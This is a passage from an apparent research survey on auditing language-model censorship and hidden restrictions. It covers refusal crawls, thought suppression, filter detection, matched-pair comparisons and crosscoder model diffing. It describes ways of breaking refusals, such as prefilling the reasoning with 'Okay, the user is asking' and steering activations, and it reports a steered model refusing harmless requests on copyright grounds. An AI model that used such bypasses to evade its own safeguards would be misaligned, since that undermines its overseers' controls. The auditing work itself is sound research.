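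Whatever the cause, Perplexity could have caught the problem by running its existing test on the production service. An audit of downloaded weights can also miss restrictions that a company adds around its model. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B on their own machines and got only 13 clear refusals from 10,030 politically sensitive prompts. The same model was much stricter on its official chat website. An audit should therefore test the version that people use, and repeat the test whenever the company changes how it runs the model.

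Naseh and colleagues also sent the 10,030 prompts to R1-1776 through Perplexity's API and found no censorship. Their paper appeared in May 2025. If they ran the test after 8 April, the result is what a successful fix should have produced.

### Thought suppression

When DeepSeek-R1-70B refuses, it usually opens and immediately closes its reasoning, then apologises. Rager and colleagues call this thought suppression. They examined 300 responses from a crawl, half of them refusals. Thought suppression occurred in 96% of the refusals (recall), but only 60% of the responses with thought suppression were refusals (precision).

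With 150 responses of each kind, these figures imply that about 144 refusals and 96 other responses had empty reasoning. Seeing empty reasoning therefore raises the probability of a refusal only from 50% to 60%. Seeing actual reasoning is more informative, because it lowers the probability to about 10%.

Thought suppression looks more useful as a sign of a restricted subject than as a sign of a refusal. Rager and colleagues found that some responses with empty reasoning were just short, harmless answers, but others were longer and followed the Chinese government's position. Naseh and colleagues built a set of 10,030 prompts that the full-size DeepSeek-R1 censored. The model gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused in 2.7%, and it skipped its reasoning before both kinds of response.

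Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found the same pattern in three smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used 1,455 prompts that researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to object to, plus 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

| Model | Sensitive prompts with empty reasoning | Harmful prompts with empty reasoning | Harmless prompts with empty reasoning | Sensitive prompts refused |
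|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 59.8% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| 7B | 75.3% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| 32B | 74.8% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 43.6% |

At least 95% of the refusals on sensitive prompts came with empty reasoning, which is consistent with the recall of 0.96. On harmful prompts, the share was 10 to 19%. The high recall for DeepSeek-R1-70B may therefore depend on how many of the 150 refusals were political, unless the Llama-based model also skips its reasoning when it refuses to help with crime.

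A crawler that recorded empty reasoning as well as refusals could find subjects on which these models never refuse but give an approved answer. It would still have to check each subject, because the models sometimes skip their reasoning on harmless questions.

### Does suppressing the reasoning cause the refusal?

Empty reasoning could cause a refusal, or the model's training could have taught it both habits together. To test this, Rager and colleagues took 100 harmless requests that DeepSeek-R1-70B normally answers and forced its reasoning to close immediately. It refused three, including a question about types of tea and their origins. With 100 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so forcing the reasoning to close rarely causes refusals on harmless subjects.

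They also looked for a weaker effect, one that makes a refusal more likely without actually producing it. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a score called a logit. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the first token is e^d times as likely as the second. Just after the reasoning closed, they compared the logits of "Sorry", which often begins a refusal, and "Okay", which they used as a reference. They then calculated

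S = [logit(Sorry) − logit(Okay)] with suppression / [logit(Sorry) − logit(Okay)] with normal reasoning

The ratio was 3.43 ± 1.21. Rager and colleagues take a ratio above 1 to mean that suppression makes refusal more likely. But this is true only if the difference with normal reasoning is positive, and they do not report the sign of either difference.

A ratio of 3.43 can mean that suppression makes refusal more likely or less likely, depending on the sign of the differences. If the difference is 1 with normal reasoning and 3.43 with suppression, "Sorry" goes from being 2.7 times as likely as "Okay" to 31 times as likely. If the differences are −1 and −3.43, "Sorry" goes from being 1/2.7 as likely as "Okay" to 1/31 as likely.

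The second case is plausible because the model normally answers all 100 requests, so it should be unlikely to begin with "Sorry". It may also be unlikely to begin with "Okay", so the sign is hard to guess. Reporting the two differences separately, or subtracting one from the other, would remove the ambiguity. The published ratio does not show that suppression encourages refusal, and the three refusals are better evidence of a small effect.

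Subjects that the model already tends to refuse are also more informative to test than harmless requests, because suppression, if it matters, probably matters most there. Naseh and colleagues tested the reverse intervention on such subjects. They started DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" and repeated the phrase if the model still wrote no reasoning. This produced both reasoning and an uncensored answer for 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts. In another 202 cases, the model reasoned but still refused or gave a stock answer.

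Cyberey and Evans restored reasoning in the 7B Qwen-based model without adding any words. They found a direction in its activations that corresponded to skipping the reasoning, and steered the model the opposite way. The model then explained why Tiananmen Square is taboo in China, which it had refused to do before.

These results suggest that skipping the reasoning helps maintain censorship on restricted subjects but rarely causes refusals on other subjects. The evidence for the first claim is not conclusive, because added words can break a refusal just by changing how the response begins, and steering may have changed more than whether the model reasoned.

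### From DeepSeek-R1-70B to DeepSeek-R1

The crawl tested DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs (a method called distillation), rather than DeepSeek-R1 itself. Any restrictions it inherited therefore had to come from the examples DeepSeek chose. Casademunt and colleagues excluded the smaller model because it told fewer falsehoods, and they suggest this may be because it started as an uncensored Llama model.

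The full-size DeepSeek-R1 has political restrictions of its own. Naseh and colleagues drew up 96 sensitive categories, mostly from articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, and asked the model 30 questions about each. It refused or gave a stock answer to every question in 66 categories. Even in the least censored category, the Great Leap Forward, it did so two thirds of the time. This supports the crawler's broad finding about Chinese politics, but it can't confirm individual entries, because the testers supplied the categories.

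There is less agreement about how censored the distilled model is. Naseh and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-70B the 10,030 prompts that the full-size model had censored, and it censored only 0.15% of them. Perplexity gave the same model a censorship score of 80.53. The two tests used different questions, and Perplexity's judges also counted overly sanitised answers, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

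A single line break might explain much of the difference in results. Cyberey and Evans ended their prompts with the marker that opens the reasoning and let the model generate what came next. If it generated one line break, it went on to reason, but if it generated two, it closed the reasoning immediately. DeepSeek's usage notes recommend supplying the marker and the first line break, which pushes the model to reason. If Naseh and colleagues followed that advice, they would have removed much of the censorship before measuring it. The same difference in setup could also have contributed to the R1-1776 result, since the 8-bit copy closed its reasoning immediately when asked about Tiananmen Square and the 16-bit copy did not.

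Distillation can also add restrictions. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in a few of DeepSeek-R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of these, the model gave censored answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5%. It also began to give censored answers on other sensitive subjects.

A few censored answers among the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1-70B could have given it broad restrictions, which may differ from those of DeepSeek-R1. The list of refused topics found in the 70B model could therefore omit subjects that DeepSeek-R1 refuses and include others that it discusses. Sending DeepSeek-R1 the crawler's requests for each listed topic would identify those it discusses, but finding the missing subjects would take a new crawl.

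## Comparing a model's answers with those of other models

An auditor can look for restrictions by asking several similar models the same questions. If one model refuses a question that the others answer, the question is probably neither dangerous nor impossible to answer. The refusal may then come from something particular to that model's training, which makes the topic a candidate restriction. This method needs only the models' responses, so it works on commercial models that do not allow prefilling. It can also find restrictions that a model has learned but cannot describe.

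The auditor first collects a pool of prompts on many topics and sends each one to the tested model and to several reference models. A judge, which can be another language model or just a list of typical refusal phrases, marks each response as a refusal or an answer. For each topic t, the auditor then calculates

D(t) = tested model's refusal rate on t − reference models' average refusal rate on t

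Suppose the pool has 20 prompts about Falun Gong. The tested model refuses 15 of them (75%), while three reference models refuse none, one and two (5% on average), so D is 70 percentage points. On 20 prompts about fraud, the tested model refuses 18 and the reference models refuse 17, 18 and 19, so D is zero. The comparison leaves out fraud, even though the tested model refuses it more often than Falun Gong, because it finds only topics on which the model differs from the reference models.

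A bigger drawback is that the method, like a fixed test set, can only find topics covered by its pool of prompts. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, describe a refusal that few testers would think to look for. They asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such cases. If a restricted subject comes up in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, a random pool of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Researchers therefore usually start from material that censors are known to have targeted.

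### Building a pool from censored articles

Naseh and colleagues first tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek-R1 censored many of them, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83%. Many of the prompts were harmful requests in a Chinese setting. Without a second model, the researchers could easily have counted DeepSeek-R1's refusals of these prompts as Chinese political censorship.

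For their own pool, they drew 96 categories from 1,965 deleted articles archived by the media organisation China Digital Times. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about these categories, and a search of two large collections of Twitter and Reddit posts found many more prompts written by real people. They then discarded every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B flagged as unsafe, and kept only those that DeepSeek-R1 censored. This left the 10,030 prompts used in their other tests. About 1,033 of these came from GPT-4o, so roughly 89% of its questions passed both filters.

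Discarding a prompt when any one of three models flags it is a strict rule. If each model wrongly flagged 5% of harmless political questions, independently of the others, the rule would discard 14% of them. That loss is reasonable when building a clean test set. It is more harmful in refusal discovery, because the discarded questions would probably be concentrated in subjects that other models also treat cautiously.

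Naseh and colleagues kept only the prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored in English, so its English censorship rate was necessarily 100%. It censored 99.6% of the same prompts in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Because of the selection, these figures can't show that the model censors more in English than in Chinese. The differences between Chinese, Korean and Farsi are more informative, since the prompts weren't selected using the model's answers in those languages.

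The reference models may also have absorbed some of the same bias. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, which used a classifier to tell sanitised Chinese text from other text, found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested. Fortune (2026) describes research on how Chinese propaganda gets into training data, although the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. If the reference models share a restriction with the tested model, D will be close to zero and the auditor will miss the restriction.

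### Comparing Chinese and American models on 145 questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They took 145 questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted a response as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human and AI judgments more than 90% of the time.

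When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu's supplement breaks the results down by subject. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. It seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies.

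Chinese models could refuse more often for reasons unrelated to censorship, such as weaker technology. Pan and Xu checked this with 30 of the questions they considered less sensitive, including ones about George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, China's law against domestic violence and Xi Jinping. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions or more cautious about everything. Training on censored Chinese text could also explain the gap, but it should matter most when the questions are in Chinese. Asking in English lowered refusals, but by much less than the difference between the two groups of models.

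Asking a question 100 times gives a good estimate of how often a model refuses that question, but it adds no new questions. The supplement therefore correctly treats each question as a single observation. On that basis, BaiChuan's refusal rate was 60 points above GPT-3.5's, with a margin of error of about 7 points. ChatGLM's was 10 points above, with the same margin, so even the smallest of the four gaps is unlikely to be due to chance.

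All 145 questions begin with "Please tell me about", which makes the models easy to compare. It also means the study could not find restrictions on other kinds of request, such as writing a protest leaflet.

### Matched pairs and the 46-model screen

A matched pair consists of two prompts alike in form, one on the suspected topic and one on a comparable topic elsewhere. The auditor gives both to the same model. A model that is cautious about all political violence should refuse both. Frank paired Tiananmen with Kent State (where American troops shot student protesters in 1970), Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans, and Tibet with Western Sahara. He covered eight topics in four tones, from neutral to provocative, which gave 32 pairs.

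Matched questions are never perfectly equivalent. Far fewer people died at Kent State than in Beijing, so a model might refuse the Tiananmen question but not the Kent State one because of the scale of the killing. Comparing several models helps with this problem. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 prompts neutrally, which suggests that the prompts themselves don't force a refusal.

Frank ran the pairs through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. His 46 models came from 28 developers. The 38 with usable data had these gaps, where a positive number means that the model censored more of the Chinese prompts:

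| Gap in percentage points | Models |
|---|---|
| Above 20 | Baidu's ERNIE (+74), Qwen3-8B (+74), Amazon Nova (+38), Meituan (+21) |
| 10 to 20 | DeepSeek v3.1, Tencent, Writer Palmyra, Upstage Solar |
| Within 10 of zero | 29 models, including those tested from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |
| −10 | GLM-4.5-air |

Frank concludes that this kind of censorship is concentrated in a few Chinese models. Chinese models do have the two largest gaps, but three of the eight models with gaps above 10 points come from Amazon, Writer and Upstage, which are based outside China. Frank suggests that Amazon Nova may have learned its pattern from training data.

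The smaller gaps may be due to chance. A pair affects the gap only if the model censors one prompt and answers the other. If the model has no bias, each such pair is equally likely to go either way. A gap of about 10 points can come from three pairs, which would all go the same way a quarter of the time. That probability falls below 5% only with six pairs, or a gap of 19 points. Most of the gaps between 10 and 20 points could therefore be chance, especially since Frank tested 38 models and some were bound to show a gap without being biased.

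His first version of the screen used only eight prompts of each kind. One prompt in eight is worth 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for one in 32. Several results changed completely:

| Model | Gap with 8 prompts | Gap with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 | +74 |

Sample size can't explain changes this large, although Frank blames it and is right that eight prompts are too few to trust. Kimi-K2's first result means that it censored at least seven of the eight Chinese prompts. A model that censored 20% of such prompts would do that about once in 12,000 attempts.

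ERNIE's results are even harder to explain. A gap of −50 with eight prompts means that it censored four fewer Chinese prompts than comparison prompts. A gap of +74 with 32 means that it censored about 24 more. If the first eight prompts were among the 32 and their results stayed the same, the other 24 pairs would have to contribute a difference of about 28, but they can contribute at most 24. Something besides the number of prompts must have changed between the two screens, such as which prompts were chosen, how they were scored or which version of the model OpenRouter supplied. Running the 32-prompt screen again would show how reliable its results are.

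### Changing only the country

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, used a similar design to test how models handle political criticism. For its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers sent ten models identical requests about ten countries and territories in March 2026. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) do not. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, in English, with the cloud platforms' optional safety filters switched off.

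There were seven types of request, each about four leaders or institutions per place and each repeated five times. This produced 13,524 usable responses out of a possible 14,000. The automatic refusal judge agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. On requests for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The average hides large differences between models:

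| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These results give reason not to treat American models as free of political restrictions. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and all five for each of the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. It wrote all five flyers about Turkey's president and four of the five about Saudi Arabia's crown prince. A pool limited to Chinese politics would have missed the refusals about the two kings. Rager and colleagues found no refusals in the China-related categories when they crawled an earlier Llama model. However, they were looking for forbidden topics, and a model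 can discuss Xi freely while refusing to write a flyer against him.

Refusal rates depended heavily on the type of request. When asked for an opinion on a government, the models refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive places. When asked for content justifying or satirising violence, they refused 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. Refusal rates that high left almost no room for a political difference to appear, so an auditor should choose requests that the reference models usually answer.

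Taiwan was an exception among the permissive places, with the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Some labels in the Oversight Board's breakdown by model appear to be wrong. The Board lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing 25% of the flyers and poems about Taiwan, but states in the same report that this model refused none for any place. The numbers are consistent if the Gemini and DeepSeek labels are switched. DeepSeek-V3.2 would then have refused 25% for Taiwan and 2.6% for the other four permissive places, which averages to the 7% in the table above. This would also fit better with what other studies have found about DeepSeek and Taiwan.

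The Board does not claim to know what caused the differences. Taiwan's result suggests that local law does not fully explain them. Some refusals mentioned danger to protesters, so they may be closer to refusals over potential harm than to political censorship. The Board also warns that the reasons models give for refusing are unreliable.

### Repeating the test over time

A single comparison can go out of date whenever a company changes its model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. Its pool of 421 topics includes 401 from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from research on Chinese censorship. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and asked each model to repeat the text of every page.

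They saved a fixed version of each page so that edits to Wikipedia could not affect the refusal rate. However, the task is unusual, and a model might copy out an article on a subject but refuse to answer a question about it, or refuse to copy an article for reasons unrelated to its subject.

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. This gap may not reflect a difference in policy, because GPT-4.1 called the text too long in about 70% of its refusals, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Excluding those refusals, both models refused about 1.2% of the pages or less. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason, because on more than 380 occasions GPT-4.1 had repeated a page longer than one it called too long. They may be right, but a model can be inconsistent about length without having a hidden restriction.

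DeepSeek's overall refusal rates looked ordinary, at 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. But on topics from research on Chinese censorship, it refused about 31% of pages, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. Overall refusal rates are of little use for finding topic restrictions, because a few restricted topics barely change the average.

AI Watchman also recorded two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. The numbers of pages were small, and GPT-5's increase on abortion came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

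To check that the abortion result was not chance, Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Page | Result in the regular test | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 |

The "Abortion" page is good evidence of a real change. If GPT-4.1 had always refused it 88% of the time, the chance of the model allowing it in two earlier rounds in a row would have been only 1.4%. The page on anti-abortion movements shows the opposite risk, because the regular test had recorded it as allowed even though the model usually refused it.

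The reason for the change is less clear. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was passing a law against distributing abortion medication that same week, but they admit any connection is speculation. OpenAI could also have updated the models for some other reason and changed these refusals by accident.

### Refusals that come from filters

On a commercial service, a refusal may come from a filter the company has put around the model. Such filters can block a question before the model receives it or remove an answer after the model has written it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the chat websites of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They asked each one 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeated the set five times, and decrypted the traffic between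 their browser and the company's servers.

The traffic showed that all five services blocked some questions immediately and removed some answers while the model was writing them or afterwards. For example, when asked who leads China, Qwen's server sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping, but the website replaced it with an error message, so a user would see a refusal although the model had answered. Three of the services also blocked questions after searching the web.

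DeepSeek's website blocked 230 of the 1,200 responses, and the model itself wrote a refusal in another 36 cases. An auditor who saw only the website and counted both as refusals would have attributed all 266 to the model's training, although filters caused 86% of them. For Kimi, filters caused 384 of 392 refusals. These shares don't measure how restricted the models are, because a model can't refuse a question that a filter has already blocked.

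How consistently a service refuses a question can help show whether a filter or the model itself is responsible. In four of the five services, blocks on incoming questions were almost always the same in all five runs. Of 349 questions whose answers a filter removed at least once, only 29 had them removed every time, because the result depended on what the model wrote. Refusals by the models themselves appeared in about three runs out of five. But consistency does not prove that a filter is responsible, since GPT-4.1 itself wrote 100 refusals for the same Wikipedia page.

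Filters may also explain why studies of DeepSeek-V3 disagree. Dai and colleagues used DeepSeek's own API, and many of the refusals they recorded were "Content Exists Risk" error codes. Naseh and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's servers, where it refused only 0.5% of the 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had censored, but gave stock pro-China answers to another 13%. In Frank's screen, which went through OpenRouter, the version that Dai and colleagues tested had a gap of −3 points. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but much of the 31% seems to have come from DeepSeek's filter. The model's training still matters, since the Oversight Board found many refusals from DeepSeek models with the cloud platforms' filters off.

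What an auditor can conclude therefore depends on the kind of access:

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chat website | What users can get from the service | Whether the model or a filter refused |
| Chat website and its network traffic | Which refusals came from a visible filter, and some of the answers it removed | How the model would have responded to blocked questions |
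| API | Refusal rates over many repeated prompts, and changes over time | Whether a change came from the model or a filter, and whether the website behaves the same way |
| Downloaded model | What the model refuses without any filter | What the company's own service adds |

For an open-weight model, the auditor can send the same prompts to a downloaded copy and to the official service. If both refuse, the restriction is probably in the model's parameters. If only the service refuses, the likely cause is a filter or a different version of the model.

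Auditors should also record error messages. Frank left out eight models because of errors, and he suspects that filtering caused the errors from several Qwen models. If so, he excluded some of the most heavily censored services he tested.

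## Comparing models from the inside to find restrictions nobody named

A crawler finds only the restrictions a model can describe, and a comparison of answers covers only the subjects in its pool of prompts. When auditors can download a model, they can also compare its activations with those of another model, which is called model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken liken it to version control, which shows programmers what changed between two versions of a program so they don't have to reread all of it. They suggest that model diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before the release, because auditors don't have to guess beforehand what to look for.

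Models from different companies store information differently. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both use 4,096 numbers for each token, but the 500th number in one doesn't correspond to the 500th in the other. GPT-OSS-20B uses only 2,880. Before comparing two models, researchers need a set of terms that describes both.

### Sparse dictionaries and crosscoders

A sparse dictionary rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction in the activation space, ideally one that corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language or the politics of Hong Kong. The dictionary approximates an activation x as

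x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of a feature and each f is how strongly that feature is active. For any one token, nearly all the f values are zero.

Models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the dictionary needs more features than dimensions. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) could be written as 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) or as 2 × (0.6, 0.8). Training limits how many features can be active at once, so it favours the shorter description. Researchers hope that short descriptions match the concepts the model uses.

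A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations into a single list of feature strengths. It then rebuilds both activations from that list, so each feature has two directions, one per model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each of their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chat logs. The crosscoders have 131,072 features, of which about 200 are active on a typical token.

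Models split text into tokens differently, so their activations don't always line up. For example, "1989" might be a single token in one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. The program extends the shorter piece until both pieces cover the same text, then pairs the activations on the last token of each. This worked for more than 99% of the 1,000 texts tested.

With an ordinary crosscoder, researchers look for differences after training by comparing the lengths of a feature's two directions:

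R = length in model A / (length in model A + length in model B)

A feature that both models use equally has R = 0.5, and one that only model A uses would have R = 1. In practice, the separation is less clean. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average R of 0.89. Training favors shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces two errors at once.

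### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves part of the dictionary for each model before training starts. In their main experiments, 5% of the features (about 6,550) belong to model A, another 5% belong to model B, and the two models share the rest. Training then minimises

L = Σ ( ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² ) + αL_aux

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' activations on the same piece of text. Each reconstruction, x̂_A or x̂_B, can use only the shared features and those reserved for its own model. Each squared term is the error in one reconstruction, and Σ adds up the errors over the training text. The last term, which has a small weight of 0.03, helps bring features that have stopped activating back into use.

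Suppose Qwen's activations on politically sensitive text have a component of length 3 in a direction with no counterpart in Llama. If no feature represents this component, it adds 3² = 9 to the squared error on every such token. A feature reserved for Qwen can remove that error. Llama's errors don't affect this feature, so training does not push it towards a compromise between the two models.

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the design on artificial data in which 102 of 2,048 concepts belonged to only one model. It recovered more of these concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually produced more false positives. They accept the extra false positives because an auditor can test and discard them, while a difference the method misses never gets tested. On the real models, an ordinary crosscoder found one broad feature about authoritarian governments, but it ranked 1,898th by R, so an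 auditor who checked only the top thousand would have missed it.

With this design, the number of exclusive features is a poor measure of how many differences there are between the models. It mostly reflects the decision to reserve 5% of the space for them, because training fills that space whether or not the models differ in thousands of ways.

### Turning a feature into a finding

A trained crosscoder contains many features, each an unlabelled direction. To find out what each feature represented, Jiralerspong and Bricken gave Claude Opus 4.1 the ten passages that activated it most and asked for a short explanation. They then mixed those passages with ten random ones and had Claude use the explanation to tell them apart. They counted a feature as interpretable if Claude classified at least 16 of the 20 passages correctly.

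Thousands of features passed, too many to examine by hand, so Claude also flagged any that seemed related to harmful or concerning behaviour. Its instructions named nine kinds of concern, including "censorship or information filtering", and ended with a catch-all for anything else. Sorting the features this way requires some idea of what might be restricted, though training the crosscoder does not. If a model refused to give advice on visiting one part of the Great Wall, Claude might explain the feature as travel writing and not flag it.

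The last step is activation steering, which changes the strength of a feature while the model writes:

x' = x + c × s × d

Here d is the feature's direction, s is the greatest strength it reached on the training text, and c is a number the researcher chooses. Setting c to 1 adds the feature at its natural maximum, and setting it to −0.5 subtracts half of that. If the model's answers change as expected, the feature influences the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. Results with c well above 1 need more caution, because the model may never reach such a state in ordinary use.

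Very few features made it through all the steps:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive features with a usable explanation | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Highlighted after steering | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Eight of the 1,063 flagged features became findings. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, about 70% of the flagged features concerned sexual content, violence or hacking. Each model had exclusive features on all three subjects, even though the two refuse similar requests. They may produce the same behaviour by different internal means, so a feature can be exclusive to one model even when both share the behaviour.

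A further check did not remove the uninteresting features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models, used it to translate a feature's direction from one model to the other, and had Claude judge whether it steered the other model in the same way. Features that failed to transfer got the top exclusivity score, but a random sample of them included features about hiking trails, leap years and a web programming framework. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a feature, but it does not show whether the feature matters.

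### Llama compared with Qwen

The clearest political result was a Qwen feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Claude's explanation did not mention alignment. It described text about human rights in China, political dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups. The screening had found a subject, and steering then showed how the feature affected answers on it:

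| Question to Qwen3-8B | No steering | Feature reduced | Feature increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance of 4 June 1989 | Refused | Described the protests, the use of the army and reports of civilian casualties | Defended the government's actions as maintaining stability |
| Hong Kong's democratic status | Praised "one country, two systems" | Described limits on elections and the prosecution of critics | Also praised the National Security Law |
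| The situation of the Uyghurs | Listed government investment and security measures alongside human rights concerns | Gave details of reported detention, surveillance and forced labour | Told other countries not to interfere |

Reducing one feature removed a refusal on the first question and a slanted answer on the second. The Hong Kong and Uyghur answers changed with c at only −0.5, so the result does not depend on extreme steering. Across 30 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, increasing the feature made Qwen's answers more favourable to the government and reducing it made them less so, while Llama's answers hardly changed.

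The evidence for the narrower features is weaker. Jiralerspong and Bricken found separate features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries, and tested them with the prompt "What's on your mind?" When they increased the Hong Kong feature to 1.5 times its natural maximum, Qwen wrote that it was loyal to the country and would never endanger national security. When they increased the Taiwan feature to three times its maximum, Qwen wrote that it was the only legitimate government of China. Reducing these features had no effect they could interpret. The steering shows that the model associates each subject with official language, but not that the features restrict its normal answers.

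A model can contain a feature for a political narrative and still not follow that narrative by default. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, and increasing it made the model praise the United States at length. But when asked without steering which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. Auditors therefore need to compare the feature with the model's unsteered answers.

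The crawler had already pointed to Chinese politics, so these results show only that the method can detect a known restriction.

### The copyright refusal

The second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a better test because its main finding was unexpected. One feature exclusive to GPT-OSS was most active on text in which an AI assistant declines to reproduce copyrighted work, especially song lyrics. Copyright was not among the nine concerns named in the screening instructions.

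Jiralerspong and Bricken asked GPT-OSS for 30 well-known works, including the opening of the first Harry Potter book and lines from Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody". When they reduced the feature, the model attempted requests it would otherwise refuse, but it usually invented the text and wrote much less coherently. Increasing the feature made the model refuse harmless requests, such as a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, on copyright grounds. The feature seems to control whether the model refuses, but reducing it does not give reliable access to the works.

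This is evidence that model diffing can reveal a restriction its users were not looking for. The discovery is less impressive because copyright is an obvious subject to test, and the crawler had already found refusals over intellectual property in other models. Nobody has yet shown that a crosscoder can find a restriction that a competent tester would not have tested for.

The same comparison found a Communist Party alignment feature in the DeepSeek model, and Jiralerspong and Bricken describe this finding as a replication in a separate model. But DeepSeek made this model by training Qwen3-8B's base model on outputs from a larger DeepSeek model, so the feature could have come from either company's training. Finding it in a Chinese model with no connection to Qwen would be a stronger replication.

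### Repeated runs and missing subjects

Training a crosscoder involves random choices, and different runs found different features. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared five runs on Llama and Qwen, three with 5% of the features reserved for each model and one each with 3% and 1%:

| Feature | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending | 3 of 5 |
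| Hong Kong | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong | 1 of 5 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 5 |
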